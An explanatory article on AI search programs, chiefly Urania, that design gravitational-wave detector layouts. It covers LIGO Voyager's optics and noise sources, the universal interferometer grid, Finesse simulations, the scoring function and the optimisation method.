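# Gravitational-wave detectors designed by AI: the proposals discussed in the September 2026 Nature review

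## What a gravitational-wave detector measures and what the Nature review reported

"Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review article published in Nature on 2 September 2026, covers computer programs that propose whole experiments. A physicist describes the available parts and the goal, and the program searches for the arrangement that best serves the goal. Such programs have been used to design gravitational-wave detectors, which register the ripples in spacetime sent out by events such as the collision of two black holes. In April 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published about 50 detector designs in Physical Review X, which they found with a search program named Urania. In simulations, the best designs can register waves up to about five times weaker than the human-designed layout used for comparison can.

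In earlier computer-aided detector design, physicists fixed the layout and software looked for the best laser power or mirror reflectivity within it. The programs in the review also choose which parts to use and how to connect them, which is called the experiment's topology. Adrien (2026), in *L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, lists quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors as fields where researchers have tried this. He writes that in several of the projects under review, the resulting layouts equalled or beat those of specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, a University of Vienna press statement of 3 September, goes further and gives "a clear yes" to the question of whether AI can develop new ideas for experiments. Adrien's wording is probably safer. Researchers have also built some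 of the proposed experiments, but the built examples cited in *ESQUERANTO* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026) are all in quantum optics, where the apparatus is far smaller than a gravitational-wave observatory.

People still choose the scientific question, set the material limits and decide how to score a layout. As Adrien points out, a layout that scores well is of little use if nobody can make it or if small imperfections ruin it. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl's Polish news report on the review, *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?*, a quick analysis is sometimes enough to see what a program has found. In other cases, physicists can confirm that a design would work but have no simple explanation of why.

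The review's 14 authors include Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, the three people behind the detector designs, so the review is not an outside assessment of their work. Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen is the first author, and Krenn, professor of machine learning in science there, is the last.

Krenn wrote his first experiment-design program as a student in Vienna. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that, starting in late 2013, he and his colleagues spent weeks trying to design an experiment that would put three photons into a particular entangled state, and every attempt failed. He then wrote MELVIN, a program that combined lasers, crystals, beamsplitters and other standard parts at random and calculated what each combination would produce. Within hours it found a working layout. Adhikari's team at LIGO, the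 American gravitational-wave observatory, later began using Krenn's software for a much larger instrument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

### Strain

A gravitational wave stretches space along one direction while it compresses space along the perpendicular one, and half a cycle later it does the reverse. Physicists measure its strength by the strain, the fractional change in length that it causes:

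h = ΔL/L

LIGO's two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, each have two perpendicular arms 4 km long. L is the length of an arm, and ΔL is the difference in length that the wave creates between the two arms. A strain of 10⁻²¹, typical of a strong signal, produces a difference of 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, which is about one four-hundredth the width of a proton.

A detector's output fluctuates even when no wave is passing, so a wave must be large enough to stand out from this noise. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, the preprint of their detector paper, define sensitivity as the noise at the readout divided by the detector's response to strain. The result, which has a separate value at each frequency, is the strain that would produce an output as large as the noise, so a lower value is better.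 The usual unit is strain per square root of a hertz, because the amount of noise depends on the width of the frequency band being measured.

Small improvements in this number let a detector register considerably more events. The amplitude of a gravitational wave is inversely proportional to its distance from the source, so a detector with half the noise can register the same event from twice as far away. It then covers eight times the volume of space and registers roughly eight times as many events, if sources are spread evenly.

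Different events produce gravitational waves at different frequencies, and a detector can perform very well in one frequency band and poorly in another. According to the preprint, signals from black holes formed from the earliest stars fall at 10 to 30 Hz, those from supernovae at 200 to 1,000 Hz, and those from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers at 800 to 3,000 Hz.

### The parts of LIGO

LIGO is a Michelson interferometer with several additions. The numbers below are for LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade that keeps LIGO's current basic layout. Krenn's team compared its designs with Voyager, which *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* (Adhikari, Arai and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail.

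A laser sends 152 watts of light towards a beamsplitter, a partly reflecting mirror that directs half of the light into each arm. The two beams reflect off mirrors at the far ends of the arms and meet again at the beamsplitter, where they interfere. The operators hold the arm lengths so that the returning light waves cancel at the output, called the dark port, and nearly all the light goes back towards the laser. When a gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the light waves no longer cancel completely, and a little light, the signal, leaks out of the dark port.

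Each arm has a second mirror near the beamsplitter, which forms an arm cavity with the mirror at the far end. Light bounces back and forth in this cavity many times. If the far mirror is almost perfect, the cavity multiplies the incoming power by about 4 divided by the inner mirror's transmission. In Voyager that transmission is only 0.2 per cent, so the power increases about 2,000 times, from about 1,550 watts entering each arm to some 3 megawatts inside. Keeping the light in the arm longer also gives the gravitational wave more time to act on it. At high frequencies, however, the wave reverses before the light has left the cavity, and its later effect on the light partly cancels the earlier one. The response of a plain arm cavity therefore falls off above a certain frequency, called its bandwidth.

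A power-recycling mirror between the laser and the beamsplitter sends back light that would otherwise return to the laser and be wasted. This raises the power at the beamsplitter from 152 to 3,100 watts.

A similar mirror at the output, the signal-recycling mirror, returns part of the signal to the interferometer. A gravitational wave at 100 Hz adds faint light at 100 Hz above and 100 Hz below the laser's own frequency. Physicists call this added light sidebands and the main laser light the carrier. Because the carrier cancels at the dark port, the light reaching this mirror is mostly sidebands. The mirror's reflectivity and exact position determine how long the sidebands stay inside and so shape the detector's response, which can be very sensitive in a narrow band or less sensitive over a broad one.

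At the readout, the detector uses homodyne detection, in which a beamsplitter mixes the signal with a reference beam, the local oscillator, before both reach the photodetectors. By adjusting the phase of the reference beam, the experimenters can measure the signal light's phase, its amplitude or a mixture of the two. The last component, a source of squeezed light, is used to reduce noise. Its light enters the dark port through a Faraday isolator, a device that sends light along different paths depending on its direction of travel.

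### Quantum noise

Photons arrive at random. If a detector receives N of them on average in a given time, the count fluctuates by about √N, as *Prospects for High-Frequency Gravitational-Wave Detection with GEO600* (2025) explains in its account of a smaller German detector. This fluctuation is called shot noise. Because the signal grows in proportion to N and the fluctuation only as √N, using a hundred times the power cuts shot noise, expressed as a strain, by a factor of ten.

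More light also pushes harder on the mirrors. Each photon transfers momentum when it reflects, and because photons arrive irregularly, the push fluctuates and shakes the mirror. This radiation-pressure noise grows with the light's power. It is worst at low frequencies, where a suspended mirror has time to move farther before the random force changes direction.

Kimble, Levin and colleagues (2000), in *Conversion of conventional gravitational-wave interferometers into QND interferometers*, set out how the two combine. For an interferometer with arm cavities and power recycling but no signal recycling, squeezed light or optical losses, the standard result is

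S = (h_SQL²/2)(1/K + K)

Here S is the quantum noise as a spectral density, that is, the square of the strain sensitivity. The term with 1/K is shot noise and the term with K is radiation-pressure noise. K itself is a number without units that expresses how strongly fluctuations in the light's power turn, through the motion of the mirrors, into fluctuations at the output:

K = 2(I/I_SQL) γ⁴ / [Ω²(γ² + Ω²)]

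I is the light power at the beamsplitter, Ω is 2π times the frequency of the gravitational wave, and γ is the bandwidth of the arm cavities in the same units. I_SQL is the power at which K equals 1 when Ω equals γ. K is proportional to the power and falls steeply as frequency rises. It is large well below the bandwidth, where radiation pressure dominates, and small well above it, where shot noise dominates. In Voyager, which adds signal recycling and squeezed light, the crossover is at about 60 Hz.

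Each frequency has a best laser power, the one that gives K = 1. At that power the sum 1/K + K is at its minimum of 2, the two noises are equal, and S = h_SQL². Too much light (K = 10) or too little (K = 1/10) raises the sum to 10.1, which makes the strain sensitivity about 2.2 times worse. Because K depends on frequency, a single laser power can be ideal at only one frequency. Raising the power to detect neutron stars at 2,000 Hz therefore worsens sensitivity at 30 Hz.

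The minimum is the standard quantum limit:

h_SQL² = 8ħ / (mΩ²L²)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m the mass of each arm mirror. Nothing about the laser appears in it. Only heavier mirrors and longer arms lower the limit, which is why designers keep asking for heavier mirrors. For 4 km arms and a frequency of 100 Hz, the 11 kg mirrors of the first LIGO give about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ per square root of a hertz. Voyager's 200 kg mirrors give about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

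The standard quantum limit is not a hard limit, as *Optical Spring Tracking for Enhancing Quantum-Limited Interferometers* (2024) notes. Kimble and colleagues explain that it applies only when shot noise and radiation-pressure noise are uncorrelated, and reflection from a movable mirror correlates them. A chance surplus of photons pushes the mirror back, which shifts the phase of the reflected light, so the phase carries a copy of the amplitude fluctuation. This copy appears as noise if only the phase is measured, but a homodyne readout can measure a mixture of phase and amplitude in which the copy and the original cancel, provided the mixture changes with frequency in the right way. Without losses, this would remove all radiation-pressure noise from the output. The team calculated that with a loss of 1 per cent of the signal power, the noise could fall to about 0.3 of the standard quantum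 limit, but only with ten times the laser power.

Physicists knew of ways past the limit 25 years before Urania's designs appeared. Kimble and colleagues analysed one that changes only the optics around a conventional interferometer, and mentioned two that alter the interferometer itself. One of these two uses two cavities in each arm, so that the output depends on the mirrors' relative speed instead of their relative position. The other uses light pressure to transfer the signal to a single small mass, whose motion a separate sensor measures.

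### Squeezed light

The electromagnetic field fluctuates slightly even in complete darkness. These vacuum fluctuations enter the interferometer through its output port and return to the readout along with the signal. *Quantum noise reduction schemes for KAGRA post-O5 upgrade* (2026), a study for the Japanese detector KAGRA, traces both kinds of quantum noise, shot noise and radiation-pressure noise, to these fluctuations. Replacing the ordinary vacuum at the output port with something quieter can therefore reduce both.

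The fluctuations of light have two components, which can be treated here as amplitude and phase. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for the product of their uncertainties. Squeezed light has less uncertainty in one component and more in the other. Squeezing the phase lowers shot noise but raises radiation-pressure noise, and squeezing the amplitude does the opposite.

A detector needs phase squeezing at high frequencies and amplitude squeezing at low ones, so the squeezing has to rotate from one to the other in between. A filter cavity, which is a pair or ring of mirrors that affects light differently at different frequencies, produces this rotation. The squeezed light reflects off the cavity, which is 300 m long at LIGO, before it enters the interferometer. If the rotation is ideal and no light is lost, both terms in the formula for S shrink by the same factor, and squeezing that cuts the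 noise power to a tenth reduces the strain noise to about 0.3 of its former value. Kimble and colleagues note that a detector operating at the standard quantum limit would then cover about 30 times the volume of space it covers without squeezing.

According to the KAGRA study, this is the only scheme for squeezing that varies with frequency to have reached working gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO introduced it for its fourth observing run, after using squeezing with a fixed angle in the third. Its performance is still well short of the ideal. Physicists state squeezing in decibels, where 10 dB means a tenth of the noise power. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) reports that the system at Hanford achieved at least 4.5 dB, measured near 1.7 kHz, for 27 per cent of the observing time in the last part of the run, up from 4 per cent in the first part.

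Losses account for much of the gap. When a mirror absorbs or scatters squeezed light, ordinary vacuum replaces what was lost. Voyager's designers assume 10 dB of squeezing at the source, with losses of 5 per cent on the way in and another 5 per cent at the readout. About 90 per cent of the squeezed light survives, so the noise power is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.19 of the unsqueezed level, which is only about 7 dB of squeezing. Anyone who proposes a layout with many more mirrors has to account for these losses, since each extra surface can lose more light.

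### Thermal noise, seismic noise and LIGO Voyager

Heat causes noise that is unrelated to the quantum nature of light. The atoms in the mirrors, in their reflective coatings and in the fibres that hold them move constantly because of heat, which shifts the reflecting surface by tiny amounts. Materials that dissipate little mechanical energy produce less of this thermal noise. In crystals such as silicon, heat also fluctuates from place to place, which adds noise by making the material expand and contract. The power of this additional noise scales as κα²T², where κ is the thermal conductivity, α the coefficient of thermal expansion and T the temperature.

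Seismic noise comes from ground motion and is worst at low frequencies. To reduce it, LIGO hangs each arm mirror at the bottom of a chain of four pendulums, which hangs from a three-stage isolation platform. A pendulum transmits very little motion at frequencies far above its own swing frequency. Seismic waves also change the density of the ground near the mirror, and so change the ground's gravitational pull on it. This effect is called Newtonian noise, and neither suspension nor shielding can block it. Voyager's designers would measure the ground motion with arrays of seismometers and subtract the estimated effect, which they expect to reduce Newtonian noise tenfold.

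Adhikari and colleagues proposed Voyager as a way to get the most out of the existing LIGO sites. It would reuse the vacuum system and the isolation platforms but replace most of the optics. The main change is that the arm mirrors would be made of crystalline silicon and cooled to 123 kelvin (−150 °C). At that temperature silicon's thermal expansion coefficient passes through zero, and the noise that depends on it disappears. Silicon also conducts heat well, so the mirrors can take more laser power before they distort. But a mirror at 123 kelvin can radiate away at most 10 watts, and the designers allow 3 of those for absorption in the coating. With 3 megawatts of light falling on the surface, the coating can therefore absorb no more than about one part in a million. Low absorption in the silicon-based coatings requires a longer laser wavelength, 2,000 nanometres instead of LIGO's 1,064.

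The designers used a model to calculate that Voyager would detect events four to five times further away than Advanced LIGO, the current instrument, and about 100 times as many, roughly one an hour. The plan called for 10 dB of squeezing, but the best anyone had demonstrated near 2,000 nanometres by 2020 was 4 dB. The photodetectors had to convert more than 99 per cent of the light into current, but the best measured value the proposal cites for a candidate type was about 94 per cent.

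Krenn and colleagues thus compared one set of simulated detectors with another, and Adhikari is first author of the Voyager proposal and a co-author of the competing designs. Voyager is hard to beat because it is much more sensitive than any LIGO detector in operation. Krenn and colleagues made it harder to beat by re-tuning its settings for each frequency range, which gives the optimised baseline. Their main comparisons include quantum noise and fluctuations in the laser's frequency and intensity. They analysed thermal noise, which Voyager's cold silicon mirrors are meant to suppress, separately in an appendix.

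## How any detector layout becomes a list of numbers

A computer can tune a fixed layout fairly easily, because laser power and mirror reflectivity are numbers that it can raise or lower a little at a time. Topology is harder to search because a mirror is either in the beam or not, so the computer can't move gradually from a layout with five mirrors to one with six. There are also far too many layouts to list them all and tune each one.

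### Counting the layouts

Krenn and colleagues estimated how many layouts a given number of optical elements can form if each is a beamsplitter or a mirror and a single laser supplies the light. They treated a layout as a tree that starts at the laser and branches at every beamsplitter. For n beamsplitters and m mirrors, the number of layouts is

2ⁿ × (2n − 1)!! × C(3n + m, 3n)

Each of the n beamsplitters can tilt either way, which gives 2ⁿ orientations. The first can only go in the laser beam, where it turns one path into three: straight on, and off to each side. Only two of these carry light at first, but a mirror added later may send light down the third, so the next beamsplitter has three possible places. It also replaces one path with three, leaving five places for the one after it. The total number of placements is therefore 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1), written (2n − 1)!!. The beamsplitters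 divide the beam into 3n + 1 stretches, and each stretch can hold any number of the m mirrors. The number of ways to distribute the mirrors is C(3n + m, 3n), the number of ways to choose 3n things out of 3n + m.

A layout with n beamsplitters has 2n + 1 open ends. Two detectors can occupy any two of these, which multiplies the count by C(2n + 1, 2). For three elements the sum is small enough to write out:

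| Beamsplitters | Mirrors | Orientations | Places for beamsplitters | Places for mirrors | Layouts | Pairs of ends for detectors | Layouts with two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 84 | 10 | 840 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 120 | 21 | 2,520 |
| Total | | | | | 225 | | 3,420 |

Five elements give 59,759 layouts, or 2,598,330 with two detectors. Eight elements give more than a billion, or about 122 billion with detectors. The preprint prints the two binomials as C(3n + m, 3m) and C(3n + 1, 2), which do not produce its totals, so this section uses versions that do. The preprint's main text also gives 3,000 layouts for four elements and two detectors, but the formula gives 89,160 and exceeds 3,000 with only three elements.

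These numbers are only a rough guide. The tree omits layouts in which light travels around a ring, or splits and recombines by another route, but Krenn and colleagues expect many of the layouts they counted to perform identically or to be useless as detectors.

Each layout also needs tuning. If each of five elements has just two adjustable numbers and a program tries ten values of each number, a single layout has 10¹⁰ combinations. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* that simulating a very small interferometer takes about 0.2 seconds. At that speed, one processor would need about 63 years to try every combination for one layout, and there are 2.6 million layouts. Better tuning methods need far fewer trials, but they would still have to run separately for every layout.

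### The universal interferometer

Krenn and colleagues defined one oversized interferometer that becomes a different detector when its settings change. They call it a quasi-universal interferometer, or UIFO. It is a square grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or a Faraday isolator at its centre and a mirror on each of its four sides. Lasers and squeezed-light sources feed the grid from the left, top and bottom, and a homodyne readout sits at the right edge.

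A beamsplitter in the grid divides light between two directions, while an isolator sends all of it in one direction. In *Differometor*, a newer simulator from Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab, light that enters an isolator from the left leaves on the right, and light from the right leaves at the bottom.

Every part has a few adjustable numbers, and a complete detector design is a list of these numbers. A laser has a power and a phase, and a squeezer has a squeezing level and an angle. A mirror has a transmission, a phase and a mass. Its phase represents its position to within a fraction of a wavelength. A beamsplitter has a transmission and a phase, and each gap between parts has a length. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers, a 4×4 grid 310 and a 5×5 grid 463.

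A list of numbers can describe different topologies because changing a mirror's numbers can effectively remove it from the layout. The shares of light that a mirror reflects, transmits and loses add up to 1. At full transmission, light passes as if the mirror were not there. At full reflection, no light gets through, so whatever lies behind the mirror has no effect on the light in front of it. A beamsplitter at full transmission lets two beams cross without mixing, and at full reflection it only turns them through a right angle.

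For example, a single cell can be set up as a plain Michelson interferometer. A laser above the cell is the only light source switched on, and the readout is to the cell's right. The beamsplitter is set to 50 per cent, the top and right mirrors to full transmission, and the left and bottom mirrors to almost full reflection. The left and bottom mirrors are then the ends of the interferometer's arms.

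Gradually lowering the top mirror's transmission to 4.9 per cent turns it into a power-recycling mirror with the transmission that Adhikari and colleagues chose for Voyager. Lowering the right mirror's transmission to 4.6 per cent turns it into Voyager's signal-recycling mirror. The cell changes continuously from one topology to another, and at every point a program can calculate whether a slightly higher or lower transmission would improve the result.

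Voyager needs more than one cell because it also has arm cavities, a filter cavity and two Faraday isolators. Krenn and colleagues show one way to reproduce its layout in the grid, making the parts it does not need transparent or leaving them unused. Voyager is therefore one of the lists that the search can reach, so the best list cannot be worse than Voyager, apart from small losses in the leftover parts. A search that ends with something worse has missed a better list that the grid contains.

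### What the grid cannot do

Some choices stay discrete, because no gradual change of a setting turns a beamsplitter into an isolator, or a laser into a squeezer. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed all such choices in advance and tuned only the continuous numbers. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, used the 3×3 grid to test their own design system, and they write each topology as a string of 21 letters, nine for the cell centres and twelve for the positions around the edge. Each centre has eight options, a beamsplitter or an isolator in any of four orientations, so the centres alone allow 8⁹ combinations, about 134 million.

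A transparent mirror also differs slightly from no mirror. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a laser set to zero has no effect, but that every mirror and beamsplitter in the simulation loses at least five millionths of the light that reaches it, and too much power can still damage it. Twenty unneeded parts lose only about 0.01 per cent of a beam that passes through once, but the loss becomes noticeable in an arm cavity, where light makes hundreds of round trips. Urania has to delete the parts to remove this loss, and it does so in a separate step.

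Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from the co-authors' research group, traces the idea of a universal grid to optical circuits for quantum computing. Physicists have proved that a large enough array of beamsplitters and phase shifters can carry out any lossless linear transformation on a set of light beams. The group argues that the UIFO, which adds isolators and mirrors that form cavities, is universal too. The name "quasi-universal" seems more accurate, since a 3×3 grid has nine centres and cannot hold a layout that needs ten beamsplitters.

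The same page gives roughly 10³⁰ possible configurations for a 5×5 grid, while people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally distinct layouts in 60 years. It does not show how the 10³⁰ was derived, but the figure is plausible. The 25 cells contain 100 mirrors, and if each is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

### How Finesse computes the sensitivity

Krenn and colleagues evaluated each list of settings with Finesse, an open-source program that physicists use to design and analyse gravitational-wave detectors. *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes*, an early paper on the program, explains that Finesse converts the user's description of an interferometer into a set of linear equations and solves them for the amplitude of the light at every point.

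Two mirrors facing each other give the simplest case. The light just inside the first mirror, a, consists of new light arriving from the laser plus light that has completed a round trip:

a = t₁a₀ + r₁r₂e^(iφ) a

Here a₀ is the incoming amplitude, t₁ is the fraction of it that the first mirror transmits, r₁ and r₂ are the fractions that the two mirrors reflect, and φ is the phase that the light gains in one round trip. Solving for a gives

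a = t₁a₀ / (1 − r₁r₂e^(iφ))

When φ is zero, the returning light adds to the new light and the cavity is in resonance. Voyager's arm cavities reach their 2,000-fold increase in power only at this point. If φ changes by a thousandth of a radian, the power falls by half. At Voyager's wavelength, this corresponds to moving one mirror by 0.16 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

A full grid produces hundreds of such equations, and its sensitivity can depend just as sharply on a single setting. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues show a case in which changing the reflectivity of one mirror shifts the whole sensitivity curve by several orders of magnitude. This makes the search difficult, because changing one number in the list can turn an excellent detector into a useless one.

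Finesse finds a detector's steady state, so its result describes a detector that is already running, with every mirror held in place. Its developers write in *A matter of perspective* (2025) that it mainly suits linear systems that change slowly.

To simulate a gravitational wave, Krenn and colleagues had the program stretch and shrink every gap in the grid at the wave's frequency, with horizontal gaps lengthening while vertical ones shorten. The response is the size of the resulting signal at the readout. No part of the grid is reserved for the detector's arms, so any long gap can serve as one. This freedom matters because most of the designs the team examined do not use LIGO's arrangement, in which a central beamsplitter feeds two arms.

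To compute the noise, Finesse follows vacuum fluctuations, including squeezed ones, from every open port to the readout. It also calculates how strongly fluctuations in each laser's intensity and frequency affect the output. Krenn and colleagues assumed lasers as noisy as those in LIGO's third observing run. The main score leaves out thermal and seismic noise.

Feng and colleagues give an explicit formula for the combined sensitivity, written for a newer simulator and not for Urania's own code:

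S(f) = √[N² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ A)² + (10⁻⁸ f F)²] / D

N is the quantum noise, and D is the response to a gravitational wave. A and F measure how much of a change in the laser's amplitude or frequency reaches the readout, and the constants set the size of the laser's fluctuations. The three noises are independent, so their squares add. A design can improve S(f) by lowering any of the three noises or by raising D.

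### The score

The search needs one number for each design, and a sensitivity curve has a value at every frequency. Krenn and colleagues reduced the curve to a loss, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

loss = ∫ log S(f) df + α × (damage penalty) + β × (detector penalty)

The integral covers the target frequency range, and α and β set the weights of the penalties. The preprint has a minus sign in front of the integral, which would reward worse detectors if S is the noise. The group's later work with Ruiz-Gonzalez has the sign used here.

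The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios. Noise in a detector can be hundreds of times higher at one end of the band than at the other, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on the noisiest frequencies. With logarithms, halving the noise changes the score by the same amount at any frequency. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean. Feng and colleagues' version compares each design with a fixed reference curve, so a score of −0.3 means that the noise is on average half the reference value. A good score does not guarantee better sensitivity throughout the band, because improvements at some frequencies can offset losses at others. For example, a design that halves the noise at half of the sampled frequencies and doubles it at the rest scores exactly zero.

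Without the penalties, the easiest way to lower shot noise would be to add more light than any mirror could survive. An example supplied with Differometor starts from Voyager's layout with random settings and tunes them without any power limits. About a third of the runs beat Voyager within minutes, but Artificial Scientist Lab warns that such a solution "probably burns the mirrors". Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that even among their random designs, more than 95 per cent broke the power limits, usually because too much light reached the photodetector.

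Krenn and colleagues used a penalty shaped like a smoothed step, close to zero below the power limit and close to its full value above it. Far above the limit, the step is nearly flat, so a small change in a setting barely changes the penalty and gives the program little indication of how to return to safe power. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues added a slope above the limit to guide the program back.

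Feng and colleagues use a penalty of 1 − T/P, where P is the power and T is the limit. A design at twice the permitted power has a penalty of 0.5, which it can offset by reducing its average noise by a factor of about 3.2. A sensitive detector that exceeds the power limit could therefore still get the best score, so they check the limits separately before accepting a result.

### Physical limits

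The limits that Krenn and colleagues imposed resemble those of Voyager:

| Quantity | Limit in the search | Value in Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an optical path | 10 cm to 4 km | 4 km arms, 300 m filter cavity |
| Mass of a suspended mirror | 10 g to 200 kg | 200 kg for the arm mirrors |
| Light lost at each element | at least 5 parts per million | 10 parts per million per round trip of the filter cavity |
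| Transmission of an element | at least 15 parts per million | 2,000 parts per million for the inner arm mirrors |
| Squeezing | at most 10 dB | 10 dB |
| Power passing through an element | at most 2 kW | about 1.55 kW at the inner arm mirrors |
| Power reflected by an element | at most 3.5 MW | 3 MW |
| Power at a photodetector | at most 10 mW | – |

The team raised the minimum path length to 5 m when it reworked three simplified designs to reduce their thermal noise. The preprint gives the cap on transmitted power as 2 kW in its table of limits but 5 kW in its description of the penalty, a difference that matters for a design running close to the limit. The caps on transmitted and reflected power differ so much because light passing through a mirror heats the material and distorts the beam, while reflected light heats mainly the coating.

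Lengths, masses and transmissions are settings, so the program can simply refuse values outside the range. The newer simulators do this by searching over an unrestricted number u and converting it to the physical setting x:

x = x_min + (x_max − x_min) / (1 + e^(−u))

The value of x stays between its limits for any value of u. Light power inside the grid cannot be limited this way, because it depends on all the settings together and is known only after the simulation has run. It has to enter the loss as a penalty instead.

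The lower limit on losses favors complicated designs. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, who use the same 5 parts per million, call it a rough estimate of what current technology allows. They assign this best case to every component, so a layout with many mirrors depends on the assumption more than a simple one does.

### Why the score uses 100 frequencies

Finesse calculates the sensitivity at one frequency at a time, so in practice the integral in the loss is a sum over sampled frequencies. Krenn and colleagues used 100. With fewer, Urania often produced designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the sampled frequencies. Such a detector gets an excellent score but is almost useless, because real signals also contain the frequencies in between.

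The physical limits leave plenty of room for this. The width of a cavity's resonance is

width = (c/2L) × (share of light lost per round trip) / 2π

where c is the speed of light and L the length of the cavity. If both mirrors of a 4 km cavity have the lowest permitted transmission and loss, 40 millionths of the light escapes or disappears per round trip, and the resonance is about 0.24 Hz wide. If the 100 samples are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 Hz, as in the newer simulators, neighbouring points near 1,000 Hz are some 57 Hz apart. A resonance of this width fits easily between them.

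Sampling more frequencies does not prevent narrow resonances, but it makes each one improve the score much less. Suppose a resonance cuts the noise a thousandfold at one sampled frequency and changes nothing elsewhere. With five samples, the geometric mean of the noise falls by a factor of four. With 100 samples, it falls by only 7 per cent. The design would need about 20 such resonances, each tuned to a different sampled frequency, to gain the same factor of four. Lowering the noise across the whole band is then usually the easier way to get a good score.

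## How the search program Urania finds and simplifies designs

Because every list of settings has a score, designing a detector means searching for the list with the lowest loss. Urania, named after the Greek muse of astronomy, runs about 1,000 searches in parallel. Each starts from a design in a shared pool and keeps adjusting the settings for as long as the loss falls. Urania runs many searches because a single one from a random list would usually get stuck at a local minimum, a mediocre design that every small change makes worse.

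### A single downhill search

The simplest downhill method is gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each setting, which give the change in the loss when that setting rises slightly. At each step, the program moves all the settings x against their slopes:

x_new = x − η∇L

The number η sets the step size, and it is hard to choose because one value has to suit every setting. A change of a thousandth of a radian in an arm cavity's phase matters, while a beamsplitter's transmission may have to change by tens of per cent. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one setting than in another, an η that takes the first to its optimum in one step moves the second only 1 per cent of its remaining distance per step, so the second needs about 70 steps to get halfway.

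Urania uses a method from 1970 called BFGS, after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, which also estimates the curvature, or how quickly each slope changes. With one setting, the idea is simple. If raising the setting by 0.1 changes the slope from −6 to −4, the curvature is about 20, and the slope should reach zero after a further 0.2. With many settings, the curvature is a table called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of settings. A 3×3 grid with 187 settings has 17,578 different entries, far too many to measure at every step. BFGS builds up an estimate B of the table's inverse from the gradients it has already calculated:

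x_new = x − ηB∇L

After each step, it corrects B to match the latest change in the gradient. Krenn and colleagues adapted the method to keep the settings within their physical limits.

Calculating the gradient is the slow part, because Finesse calculates a detector's sensitivity but not how it varies with each setting. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, who include all three of Urania's creators, explain that a program has to change each setting slightly and run the simulation again. For a 3×3 grid with 169 settings, one step takes 170 simulations of about 1.2 seconds each, or more than three minutes. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's web page, Urania uses exact gradients, which would avoid this delay, but the preprint lists a simulator that can supply them as a future project.

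### The pool of designs

Krenn and colleagues fill the pool with thousands of starting designs, which are either all random or include some that Urania has already found for another frequency range. Each parallel search then draws one design from the pool and is more likely to draw a better one.

The probabilities follow a Boltzmann distribution. In physics, this distribution gives the chance of finding a system in a state of a certain energy at temperature T. Here the loss takes the place of the energy. The preprint names the distribution without printing a formula, but the standard form is

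p_i = e^(−L_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−L_j/T)

where p_i is the probability of drawing design i, L_i is its loss, and the sum runs over the whole pool. T is now just a number that sets how strongly the draw favours good designs. The following example is illustrative, with a pool of three designs and invented losses:

| Loss of the design | Chance at T = 0.25 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
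| 1 | 98.2% | 66.5% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 24.5% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 9.0% | 30.1% |

At a low temperature, nearly every search starts from the current best design. At a high temperature, each design is almost equally likely to be chosen, so the program spends most of its time on poor designs. The right temperature also depends on the size of the pool. If one design has a loss of 1 and a thousand others have a loss of 3, then at T = 1 the best design is chosen in fewer than 1 per cent of draws.

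Before each search, Urania adds a little random noise to the design's settings. Without it, a design that an earlier search had brought to a local minimum would stay there, and two searches that started from the same design would follow the same path. With the noise, the search may reach a nearby minimum with a lower loss. The noise has to be small because too much would ruin a good design.

If the search ends with a better design than the one it started from, the new design replaces the old one in the pool. Otherwise the pool stays the same. Urania then draws another design and searches again.

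Like Urania, evolutionary algorithms keep a population of designs and favour the best, but they change designs at random instead of using gradients. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's page, which gives no measurements, gradient methods converge orders of magnitude faster on a problem of this size. The advantage is probably smaller for Urania than for a program with exact gradients, because an evolutionary algorithm could test about 170 random variants with the computation Urania needs for one gradient.

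### Computing time and sudden jumps

The whole search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, which is 171 years on one processor core or about two months on a thousand. At 1.2 seconds per simulation, that is enough time for some 4.5 billion simulations, or about 26 million downhill steps on a grid with 169 settings. The real number of steps may have been quite different, because larger grids have more settings and take longer to simulate. Developing and running the algorithms took roughly two years, Krenn says in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, a press statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, where he then worked.

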